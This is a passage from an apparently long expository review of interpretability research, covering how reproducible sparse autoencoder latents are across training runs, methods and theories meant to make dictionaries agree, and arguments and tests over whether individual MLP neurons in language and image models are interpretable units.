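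Two SAEs can contain the same latents in a different order, so comparing them requires a matching rule. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs the latents of two SAEs one-to-one so that the average cosine similarity within pairs is as high as possible. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both runs paired it with the same latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. The two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their latents. A pair with 131,072 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent.

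These matches are not due to chance. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) rotated one of two dictionaries at random, which preserves the angles between its directions but destroys any correspondence with the other dictionary. After the rotation, no pair of directions across the two dictionaries reached 0.7.

Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs for Pythia-160M. About 35 per cent of an SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these latents had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting its activity. The latent paired with it in another SAE responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. A latent that makes sense to a reader may therefore not appear in another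 training run.

The overlap also depended on the experimenter's settings. It fell when the SAEs had more latents in total or more active at once, and it rose with longer training. On GPT-2, SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. So the activation rule affects both which latents appear and how reproducible they are.

Every run used the same model, text, prior and training procedure, so these alone do not determine the dictionary. This may be because the objective has several equally good solutions, or because it has a single best one that training fails to reach. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the objective's many local optima, where training can stop. They conclude that an SAE offers a useful way to divide up activation space, but that its latents are not a complete list of the features a model uses. Their result does not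 show whether the latents that reappear across runs are features the model uses.

### Which latents reappear

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents each. For every latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. On average, a latent had a match in about 75 per cent of them. Many latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few fell in between.

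Removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing unstable ones. This was true even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents, to compensate for their being active less often. Descriptions of unstable latents mostly mentioned word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, while descriptions of stable latents more often mentioned phrases, grammatical roles or topics. GPT-5 could tell the two kinds apart from the description alone 88 per cent of the time.

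The unstable directions differed from run to run but lay in much the same subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many sets of directions describe this subspace about equally well and that each run finds a different one. This is the ambiguity Wx = (WQ)(Q⁻¹x), with a Q that mixes only the unstable directions. If they are right, the activation vectors determine the subspace, but the sparsity prior is too weak to determine the directions within it. However, the subspace takes up about 60 per cent of the layer's dimensions, so the agreement between runs is fairly loose.

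Lim and colleagues varied the number of active latents in SAEs for Pythia-70M, training three seeds at each setting. With 64 active latents, 64 per cent of all latents reappeared in both other runs. The share fell to 56 per cent with 128 and 3 per cent with 256. Most latents at 256 were almost never active, but even among the rest only about 16 per cent reappeared. Someone who tried only 256 would have concluded that Pythia-70M has hardly any reproducible features.

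They also found that latents whose directions lie close to others in the same dictionary are the most likely to reappear in other runs. They had expected the reverse, since an isolated direction seems harder to miss. The matches look sound, because matched latents from different runs were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90.

### More training data

A dictionary can keep changing after reconstruction has almost stopped improving. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was only modestly worse at 5 million tokens and nearly as good at 25 million. By Paulo and Belrose's matching rule, the share of latents in common with the 500-million-token SAE rose from 2 per cent at 5 million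 tokens to 29 per cent at 50 million for BatchTopK, and from 28 to 47 per cent for ReLU.

Even these figures may be too high for SAEs with different seeds. Ghosh and colleagues list three matched pairs as examples, and in two of them the latent has the same index in both SAEs. Independent starting weights would almost never produce this, so the SAEs probably began from the same weights. Paulo and Belrose describe a similar case, in which another group matched latents between neighbouring layers in the Gemma Scope collection, but all of the collection's SAEs had started from the same seed.

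### Agreement from added constraints

Several groups have tried to make SAEs agree by narrowing the range of possible solutions. In an ordinary SAE a decoder direction can point anywhere. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, require each direction to be close to a weighted average of real activation vectors. They first condense the activation vectors of an image model into 32,000 cluster centres c₁, c₂ and so on, which then stay fixed. Each direction has the form

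wᵢ = aᵢ₁c₁ + aᵢ₂c₂ + … + eᵢ,

where the weights aᵢⱼ are nonnegative and add up to 1, and eᵢ is a correction of limited size. Training adjusts only the weights and the corrections.

On the image model DINOv2, the average cosine similarity between matched directions from different runs was 0.93, compared with 0.54 for TopK. Explained variance was almost the same, at 0.893 and 0.895. But some of the agreement comes from how the dictionary is initialised. In Fel and colleagues' pseudocode, direction i starts exactly at centre i, so runs that use the same centres start from the same dictionary.

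The constraint also made the directions more alike, raising the dictionary's coherence from 0.73 to 0.97. About 17 per cent of the directions' total squared length lay along a single line, compared with 0.7 per cent for TopK. Similar directions make it harder to tell which latent should be active, so a more reproducible dictionary can leave the latents' activation strengths less certain.

A test with known answers gives better evidence for the archetypal constraint. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and gave each SAE one latent per object. They measured how accurately a single latent predicted whether an object was present. On DINOv2, the archetypal SAEs scored about 0.95 and TopK scored 0.81. Always answering "absent" would score between 0.56 and 0.80, depending on the size of the set.

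Wang and colleagues impose an order on the latents instead. Their SAE has to reconstruct each activation vector from its first latent alone, from its first two, and so on, with training averaging the error over these cases. The most useful latents should then come first in every run. They tested this on artificial data with 100 features in 80 dimensions:

| SAE | Similarity between runs | Similarity to the true directions |
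|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Ordered | 0.66 | 0.81 |

The ordinary SAEs resembled each other more than they resembled the true features. Independent errors should have had the opposite effect, so the SAEs probably shared some errors. Ordering helped a great deal here, but less on Gemma-2-2B. On that model, the order of the latents was more consistent across ordered SAEs than across Matryoshka SAEs, but their directions were less consistent on average. Only the first one or two thousand of the 4,096 latents were more stable than in the Matryoshka SAEs.

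A third approach starts from a theorem about when an SAE is identifiable, meaning that independent runs give nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same strengths. The strengths need separate attention because Nelson and colleagues prove that, with some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct equally well while activating different latents. They also prove that both the dictionary and the strengths are nearly determined if the reconstruction error is small, the latents occur in varied combinations, and the dictionary roughly preserves length for those combinations. The last condition is a weaker form of the restricted isometry property, which covers all combinations.

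Their most elaborate SAE allows negative strengths, penalises dictionaries that distort length, and replaces the one-step encoder with a five-step one. The table compares it with TopK. Overlap is the number of latents active in both runs on an input, divided by the number active in at least one.

| Data | Similarity of directions, TopK | Similarity of directions, new SAE | Overlap, TopK | Overlap, new SAE |
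|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 0.606 | 0.999 | 0.113 | 0.997 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.813 | 0.797 | 0.398 | 0.375 |
| DINOv2 | 0.836 | 0.807 | 0.519 | 0.356 |

On artificial data the agreement was almost perfect. On the two real models it was worse than with TopK, although the new SAE reconstructed the activation vectors better. Most of the differences were small, but the overlap on DINOv2 was almost a third lower. Nelson and colleagues attribute the weaker agreement to training difficulties. Another possible reason is that the artificial vectors were exact sums of a few fixed directions, while the real ones may not be.

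### Whether agreement is evidence

Comparing seeds measures only the errors that vary from run to run, so it misses any error that the prior causes every time. In the three-feature example with a known dictionary, minimum norm always returns (1/3, 1/3, 2/3) for the activation vector (1, 1), whether the true feature values are (1, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1). A researcher who fixed the whole dictionary in advance would get perfect agreement between seeds without learning anything about the model.

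Any added constraint removes solutions, so it tends to raise agreement between runs even when it removes correct ones. This agreement is evidence about the model only if there is an independent reason to believe the constraint. The collages provide one for archetypal SAEs, at least for objects in images, because the collage score depends on the objects and not on how closely two runs match.

Disagreement between SAEs is easier to interpret. Nelson and colleagues argue that if two SAEs find different mechanisms, they cannot both be correct. But a model may have far more features than an SAE has latents, in which case two SAEs could find different features and both be correct.

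### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that such a list exists and that larger SAEs find more of it. The main obstacle to this argument is feature splitting, where a larger SAE often has several narrower latents in place of one broad latent. This suggests that the features depend on dictionary size.

The theory has a single postulate. There is a dictionary W of n features such that y = Wx for every text, where x is nonnegative and has at most s active features. The dictionary must also satisfy

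‖Wv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for some fixed γ above zero and every v with at most 2s nonzero entries. This is the lower half of the restricted isometry property, and it ensures that no two sets of s active features produce the same y. Peng and colleagues call the features in W atomic.

From this they prove that the dictionary is unique in a stronger sense than Hillar and Sommer had shown. They assume that the texts cover every set of s features, with enough variation in strength within each set. Any other dictionary that meets the same length condition and reproduces every activation vector exactly then faces these limits:

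- It cannot manage with fewer than s active features on every text.
- If it has n directions and at most s active features, it is W itself, apart from the order of the columns.
- If it has fewer than n directions, some text requires at least 2s active features.

Hillar and Sommer's theorem applies only when the size and sparsity are the same. Peng and colleagues verified their proofs with the proof checker Lean.

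Real SAEs have too few latents for an exact reconstruction, so the link to experiments is a second theorem, the recovery principle. Let pᵢ be the share of texts in which feature i is active, with the features sorted from most to least frequent, and let

T(m) = pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + … + pₙ

be the combined frequency of all features after the first m. Suppose an SAE has m latents, the correct s, and a reconstruction error within a constant factor of the lowest possible. It then recovers every feature with

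pᵢ ≥ C · T(m),

where C does not depend on m or n. The theorem also requires that no feature always accompanies another. In any pair, each must sometimes occur without the other.

Peng and colleagues explain the idea with the example of someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. A single word for both would be convenient, but describing a tree on its own would then take that word and another for "no sidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work better, and they remain useful as the vocabulary grows.

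The frequency condition is very strict. If pᵢ is proportional to 1/i², then T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, and the theorem covers about √(m/C) features. Even with C = 1, that is only 64 features for an SAE with 4,096 latents and 362 for one with 131,072. If pᵢ is proportional to 1/i, as word frequencies roughly are, the theorem covers no features once n is more than about 2.7 times m. Peng and colleagues say that the bound is loose and that SAEs recover far more features in their simulations. The theorem gives a reason to expect frequent features to persist but does not predict how many will.

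They extend the principle to a general feature that is active whenever one of its specific features is. This extension requires that a specific feature can be stronger than the general one. That condition rules out absorption, because with absorption the general latent would sometimes need a negative value.

The extension suggests an explanation for splitting. Suppose a model has features for pets, dogs and cats. An SAE with only one latent available for them does best with a mixture that responds to all pets. With two latents, it does best with one for dogs and one for cats, so the latent for pets disappears. With three, it can represent all three features, and the latent for pets returns.

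### Tests on two embedding models

An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector. Peng and colleagues used two such models, Gemini Embedding 2 (3,072 dimensions) and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B (4,096 dimensions). They trained TopK SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on embeddings of about 90 million texts, with between 32 and 128 latents active for each text.

The theory predicts that many latents in a small SAE will have a match in every larger one. At 4,096 latents, 73 per cent of the directions for Gemini and 69 per cent of those for Nemotron had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with a partner in each of the five larger SAEs. The results for Gemini at three sizes, with a comparison between seeds, were:

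| Latents | Matched in an SAE of the same size with another seed | Matched in every larger SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% |

The figure of about 70 per cent is therefore the most favourable of the three. It also depends on sparsity. When Peng and colleagues raised the number of active latents in the 4,096-latent SAEs from 32 to 128, persistence fell to 59 per cent for Gemini and 64 per cent for Nemotron.

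The middle column of the table helps reconcile the theory with Paulo and Belrose's results. The share of latents that two seeds have in common falls as SAEs grow, but the number rises, from 470 to 3,564 to 17,856. One would expect this if larger SAEs found a growing list of frequent features plus many rare latents that differ between runs. Frequent latents were indeed more likely to persist. But rare latents would be less reproducible even if there were no atomic features, because training includes fewer examples of them.

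The theory also predicts that SAEs trained on different texts will share the features that are frequent in both. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text. Any two of these SAEs shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their directions. For principal components, the overlap was at most 15 per cent and usually about 1 per cent. Only two of the ten pairs of collections had no texts in common, because one collection contained the other four, and most of those overlapped with each other.

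The last prediction is that large SAEs will recover general and specific features together. Peng and colleagues tested this on three hierarchies: the first letters of words, places and their continents, and the classification of living things. For each category, they chose the latent that identified it best and scored that latent on new examples. The average score was highest at 65,536 or 131,072 latents at every level of all three hierarchies. However, a larger SAE also has more latents to choose from, which can raise such scores even when the latents are random.

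As predicted, a general latent for words starting with A disappeared and then returned as the number of latents increased. At 512 latents, one latent was active on 96 per cent of words starting with "ab" and 88 per cent of those starting with "ap". At 2,048 latents, the best latent for the letter A covered only 24 and 34 per cent of these words, respectively, and "ab" and "ap" had latents of their own. At 131,072 latents, coverage rose to 95 and 93 per cent.

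But the number of active latents had also changed, from 32 in the 2,048-latent SAE to 128 in the largest. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs 128 active latents, the general latent no longer disappeared. They suggest that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents. This agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's warning about a low L0, but it means the return of the latent for A is not evidence that size has an effect.

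### Controls for the prior and the text

All of these SAEs used TopK with nonnegative strengths, so none of the comparisons could reveal an error that this prior causes every time. In the earlier example of two features, one of which never occurs alone, training with the L1 objective favors a latent for the pair. Changing the seed, adding data or using a second dataset in which the features occur together in the same way would not correct this. The recovery principle excludes such cases by requiring each feature to occur without the other, but features in real text may not meet this requirement.

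Principal components are a weak comparison because they have their own source of instability. When several components have nearly equal variance, a small change in the data can rotate them among themselves, so individual components fail to match even though together they span almost the same space. K-means clustering would be a stronger comparison because it can return as many directions as an SAE, and similar collections of text should produce similar clusters. Peng and colleagues ran k-means on the same embeddings with up to 131,072 clusters, but they used it to compare how often clusters and latents occur.

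The theorems do not fill this gap, because they assume that the activation vectors are sparse sums. Observing the predicted persistence supports this assumption only to the extent that persistence would be unlikely if the assumption were false. But representing frequent patterns first helps any method lower the average error, whether or not those patterns are atomic features.

The most direct way to control for the prior is to change it while keeping the embeddings the same. One could train SAEs with an L1 penalty, with negative strengths allowed, or with a distance-based encoder such as SpaDE, and count how many of the persistent TopK directions reappear. If the atomic features exist, methods that can represent them should find many of the same frequent directions. Bhalla and colleagues found only weak matches between the latents of different kinds of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B, which counts against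 the theory. However, they did not look specifically at latents that persist across sizes.

An experimenter could test the postulate itself by drawing artificial vectors from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the embeddings, then training TopK SAEs of all nine sizes on them. These vectors contain no sparse features, so any persistence of directions would come from the prior and the covariance. If almost none of the directions persisted, the 70 per cent that persisted for real embeddings would be good evidence of structure beyond the covariance.

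That structure could still come from the text. Peng and colleagues matched about 11,000 of the 131,072 latents between Gemini and Nemotron, counting two latents as a match if their activity on the same texts had a correlation of at least 0.7. The two models may have learned the same concepts, or both may pass on the same patterns in their input. Since Nemotron's weights are public, anyone can randomise them, run the same texts through the randomised model and repeat the tests. Directions that persist equally well in that model would not be evidence of anything Nemotron learned.

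## Taking the model's own neurons as the units

Instead of solving for more features than a layer has dimensions, a researcher can study the model's own neurons. These are the hidden units of the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network inside each transformer layer. Anyone with a copy of the model can read their values exactly, so there are no aliases to choose among using minimum norm, sparsity or nonnegativity. Unlike an SAE, this approach doesn't require a separate training run whose seed could change the answer. But the researcher has to assume that single neurons, rather than combinations of them, are the right units.

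### Neurons and the residual stream

In Llama-3.1-8B, each MLP reads a vector r of 4,096 numbers and has 14,336 neurons. For neuron i it computes two weighted sums of r, called gᵢ and uᵢ, and the neuron's value is

hᵢ = SiLU(gᵢ) · uᵢ.

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. It is near zero when g is very negative and near g when g is large, so g works as a gate. When the gate is open, u decides whether the neuron's value is positive or negative. Each neuron also has a fixed output vector wᵢ, and the MLP's output is

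m = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + hₙwₙ.

This has the same form as y = Wx, with 3.5 columns per dimension. m alone does not determine h, because the matrix has a null space of at least 10,240 dimensions. A researcher with the model can record h before the multiplication instead of inferring it from m.

The MLP adds m to the residual stream, the running sum that all layers read from and write to. The axes of this stream have no special role in the computation. Suppose someone rotated every vector that the model writes to the stream, along with the weights of every part that reads from it. The individual numbers in the stream would change, but inner products stay the same when both vectors rotate together, so every neuron would keep its value and the model would produce the same text. The architecture therefore gives no reason to expect any individual number in the stream to have a meaning.

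Neurons are different because the activation function acts on each of them separately. For example, if two neurons have inputs (1, −1), ReLU turns them into (1, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). In general, one can reorder or rescale neurons without changing what the network computes, but one can't mix them. Researchers call axes that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis.

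A privileged basis somewhat favors putting unrelated features in separate neurons. If one feature raises a ReLU neuron's input and another lowers it, the second can hide the first when both are present. This effect is weak for features that almost never occur together, which are the ones superposition is supposed to combine. The argument therefore makes neurons only a reasonable first guess. It also covers only part of the model. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, chief technology officer of the interpretability company Goodfire, treats MLPs as already fairly sparse but expects the residual stream to need something like the block-sparse methods.

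*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a study of a one-layer transformer, treats each neuron as having several meanings. It replaces the neurons with the features of a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts an MLP's output from its input. The paper states that weights between these features are generally easier to interpret than weights between neurons.

The study also describes a difficulty that remains even with the right units, because the residual stream that connects them has fewer dimensions than there are units. In the small model, the largest direct weight from the token "IN" is to "utions" as the next token, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. Other parts of the model usually override this weight, which only ever makes predictions worse. A large weight between two neurons could be a similar accident, so a researcher has to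 check on real text whether the connection matters.

### A circuit for subject and verb

For several years, experimental evidence seemed to count against using neurons as the units. One way to compare kinds of unit is to look for a circuit made of each, meaning a small set of units that accounts for a model's behaviour on one task. Researchers generally believed that circuits made of neurons had to be much larger than circuits made of SAE latents. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* traces this belief to two choices of method.

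The task was subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". Harder examples put another noun in between, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb should be "does". The experimenters measured d, the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one. They gave every unit an attribution score, an estimate of its effect on d, using 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences. They kept the units with the highest scores and set all the others to their average values. On 40 new pairs, they then calculated

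faithfulness = (d_circuit − d_none) / (d_model − d_none),

where d_none is the result with every unit at its average. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model. They also ran the reverse test, with the circuit at its average and everything else intact. If the circuit includes all the units that matter, the same fraction should then be near 0.

The experimenters first had to choose which numbers to count as neurons. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output m, whose 4,096 axes are those of the residual stream. Switching to h, the values before the final multiplication, made the circuits about 100 times smaller. One would expect this if the activation function makes the axes meaningful.

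The second choice was the attribution method. Most earlier work used Integrated Gradients, which moves a unit's value in steps from its value on one sentence to its value on the other and averages the gradient of d along the way. This needs many passes through the model, ten in this experiment, and earlier work had found it noisy in deep networks. The experimenters replaced it with RelP, which needs one pass. RelP multiplies the change in a unit's value by the gradient in a simplified copy of the model that replaces each nonlinear step with multiplication by a fixed number.

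SiLU shows why this can help. At g = −1.28 its value is −0.28 but its slope is zero, so an ordinary gradient would assign the input no effect. RelP treats SiLU(g) as g times 0.22, the factor at this point, and so accounts for the whole value. The experimenters used the simplified copy only to rank the units, and tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

With Integrated Gradients, circuits made of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits made of SAE latents. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests, and the difference from SAEs disappeared. The model has 458,752 neurons, and the same neuron at two tokens counts as two units in the total of 200.

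The model and its neurons were the same for both conclusions. An attribution method identifies a candidate circuit. If that circuit works, a circuit of that size exists, but the method may have missed a smaller one. The earlier results were therefore upper limits on the size of neuron circuits, though researchers had taken them as measurements. The same caution applies to the tie between neurons and SAEs. RelP helped SAEs of the MLP output only slightly and those of the residual stream not at all, but a method designed for SAE latents might find smaller circuits for them too.

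A small circuit may also be hard to interpret. Two hundred neurons could control agreement even if each had five unrelated roles elsewhere. An experiment with a two-step question, naming the capital of the state that contains a given city, gives better evidence of what neurons represent. The experimenters found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as getting from the city to its state, and changed the model's answer by altering them.

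### Cats, cars and V shapes

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published in October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues that most neurons have been readable all along. He starts with the best-known evidence against this, a neuron in the 2014 image-recognition network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's introduction, *what are polysemantic neurons*, gives the usual interpretation that two unrelated features happened to end up in one neuron. According to the textbook chapter *Features*, researchers had looked for a shared quality such as "curvedness" or "sleekness" and rejected it because snakes and ferrets did not activate the neuron.

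Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape, which appears in both a cat's pointed face and a car seen at an angle. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron is also active for the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* adds V-shaped flames to the list.

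These extra examples matter more than the cats and cars, because the two descriptions disagree about them:

| Image | Prediction of "cat or car" | Prediction of "V shape" |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed cat face | active | active |
| V-shaped flame | inactive | active |
| Round-faced cat | active | inactive |
| Snail's shell | inactive | inactive |

The flame supports the V-shape explanation. A round-faced cat would test whether the V shape fully explains the neuron's activations, and there are reasons to doubt that it does. A 30 October revision of the essay says that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V in common. AISafety.info also lists cat legs among the things that activate it, and these fit the explanation only if a pair of legs counts as a V.

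InceptionV1 also has many late neurons that nobody could interpret. Cammarata attributes them to the network's design rather than superposition. After retraining it with later improvements to the architecture, but the same size and data, he found 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds, but these neurons did not combine unrelated things. If this holds up, some of the apparent disorder came from the poor design of one network that the field had used as its standard example, rather than from the prior or the data.

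The essay explains most remaining cases in language models by what Cammarata calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts by responding to one pattern, then comes to respond to others during training, each related to the one before. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call them unrelated.

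### Ninety per cent of what

Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's value. The gate formula allows the same neuron to be strongly positive on some inputs and strongly negative on others, adding w to the residual stream when positive and −w when negative. Counting poles separately is the same decision as giving a two-ended feature two nonnegative latents. A neuron that is positive for one subject and negative for an unrelated one therefore counts as two poles with one main job each. If a neuron's two poles were independent, 90 per cent of poles having one main job would mean that 81 per cent of neurons had one main job at each pole.

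Cammarata explains in a footnote to the essay how much the figure depends on other settings. One is how weak an activation can be and still count. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and people around him, and one for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Another is what counts as one thing, such as whether similar idioms in two languages should be counted together. Cammarata presents the number as a rough indication and doubts that a single score is important.

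Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable by its most generous measure. He now puts the share with one main meaning in the same model at about 70 per cent, based on a random sample of 500, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The model's weights have not changed, so the whole increase comes from better tools and a different standard, though how much comes from each is unclear. The 2023 project scored each description by how well a language model could use it to predict the neuron's activity, which is harder than finding a common theme in a set of examples.

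### What a neuron adds

Most descriptions of neurons are based on the inputs that activate them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, looks at the outputs instead. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and in text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The two topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the token "John" more likely. An existing automated description of when the neuron is active does not mention John.

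They find that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved a neuron's output to other layers, it meant roughly the same thing in most of them. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to that fact.

The 1 per cent and Cammarata's 90 per cent measure different things, so the first does not confirm the second. Shone and Dunlap count what a neuron contributes on one occasion, whereas the essay is about whether all of a pole's strong activations belong together. The architecture also makes a neuron's output look more uniform than its inputs, because the output is always the same vector apart from its size and sign. This does not settle whether the vector carries one concept. The low figure is evidence that it usually does,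 but someone still has to decide which concepts are unrelated.

### Naming as a choice among solutions

Measuring a neuron's activations requires no prior, but naming what the neuron responds to does. A list of examples does not determine a concept, just as an activation vector does not determine its features. If a neuron responds to cat faces and car fronts, it could be named for a V shape or for two round spots side by side, the eyes or headlights. Both names fit, and only a further example, such as the corner of a pool table, rules out the second. People have far more concepts than examples to check them against, so some name will fit almost any short list.

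A rule that prefers one broad concept to several narrow ones is therefore a prior. Like sparsity, it favours the solution with a single active entry, even if two are actually active. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects to Cammarata's essay on roughly these grounds. According to IBTimes UK, he thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look like mixtures to him. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Chris Potts of Stanford regards the essay as little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026).

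The essay's examples differ a good deal in how much they leave to the reader's interpretation. One neuron responded mostly to "pr" but also to encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. Decoding the addresses and translating the Bengali turned up "pr" words in both. Anyone can repeat that check, and it could easily have failed. At the other extreme, the essay describes a neuron for the sense of righteousness when a cheap purchase works better than an expensive one. A reader with this description in mind can probably find something like it in many passages about shopping.

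A reader who is unwilling to see a shared quality in a neuron's examples also has a prior. The researchers who gave up after "curvedness" and "sleekness" had tried only a few of the possible qualities, yet their failure became a standard argument that no shared quality existed. *polysemanticity is a misnomer* gives the example of someone whose language has separate words for a gate for people and a gate for vehicles, and who might think the English word "gate" has two unrelated meanings. Neither a willing nor an unwilling reader can settle whether the examples share a quality by looking at them again.

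Neuroscientists have met this problem with biological neurons. In Harvard's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons ‘want’*, Binxu Wang warns against calling a cell that responds to a picture of a cat a "cat neuron". The researchers chose the pictures, so the label may reflect their choice more than what the cell responds to most. Wang and Carlos Ponce instead used a generative model to create images guided by the neurons' responses, which can reveal patterns that nobody thought to include.

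### Named neurons and complete explanations

Nanda's other objection applies even if every neuron is named correctly. Hindustan Times reports his concern that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. A neuron for pointed objects could have a harmful role when it is active with, say, a neuron for socks. Llama-3.1-8B has about 10¹¹ pairs of neurons, and a list of names for its 458,752 neurons doesn't show which pairs have a joint effect.

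*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, provides some evidence that most neurons can be ignored on any one token. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' neuron values to zero, the model's prediction error, or loss, rose by only 2.9 per cent. The remaining values are mostly strong activations, which descriptions cover best.

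A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* by inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons each of 23 models needs when its loss is allowed to rise by the same 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of dense (not mixture-of-experts) models.

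Small circuits for chosen questions are compatible with explanations of whole predictions that are too long for a person to read. The circuit of 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement accounts for one choice between two verb forms, with everything else held at its average value. Predicting the next token in ordinary text involves grammar, topic, style and facts all at once. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models, as *Media Monitor* reports.

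The reply also includes a control for the apparent selectivity of expert neurons. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons' strongest activations fell on only a few distinct tokens. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with k-means clustering instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their selectivity in those models therefore came from how the tokens were sorted before they reached the neurons. It is not known whether this is also true of the model that Tigges and colleagues used, since its router depends much less on which token it receives.

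### A blind test of the names

A name that came from a set of examples cannot get much support from the same examples. It has to predict the neuron's activity on text that the person or model choosing the name has not seen. Tigges and colleagues tested their descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model used a description to decide whether a passage would activate the neuron, and was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.
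- A model simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values in place of the real ones repaired 73 per cent of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the most that could be repaired.
- A model used the description to write new text, which activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The third test is close to Wang and Ponce's method and is hard to pass with a vague description. Passing it shows that the description includes something that strongly activates the neuron, but the description could still leave out something else the neuron responds to. For example, one neuron in the study responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. A description that mentioned only Colorado would be enough to write text that strongly activates it.

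The first test is easier than it looks, because random text rarely resembles the passages that activate a neuron. Suppose a neuron is active in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge correctly classifies 95 per cent of active passages and 95 per cent of inactive ones. Among 100,000 ordinary passages, the judge would correctly pick out 95 of the 100 active ones and wrongly pick out 4,995 others, so fewer than 2 per cent of the passages it picked would be active.

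A stricter test would fix every name before anyone looks at the test passages. The passages should include near misses, such as text about Utah for a Colorado neuron, and samples from all levels of activation, not only the strongest. Some should come from sources not used in the naming. The judge should not know which name belongs to which neuron. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether descriptions hold outside the data they were made from. This matters because people want interpretability to warn them of behaviour they have not yet seen.

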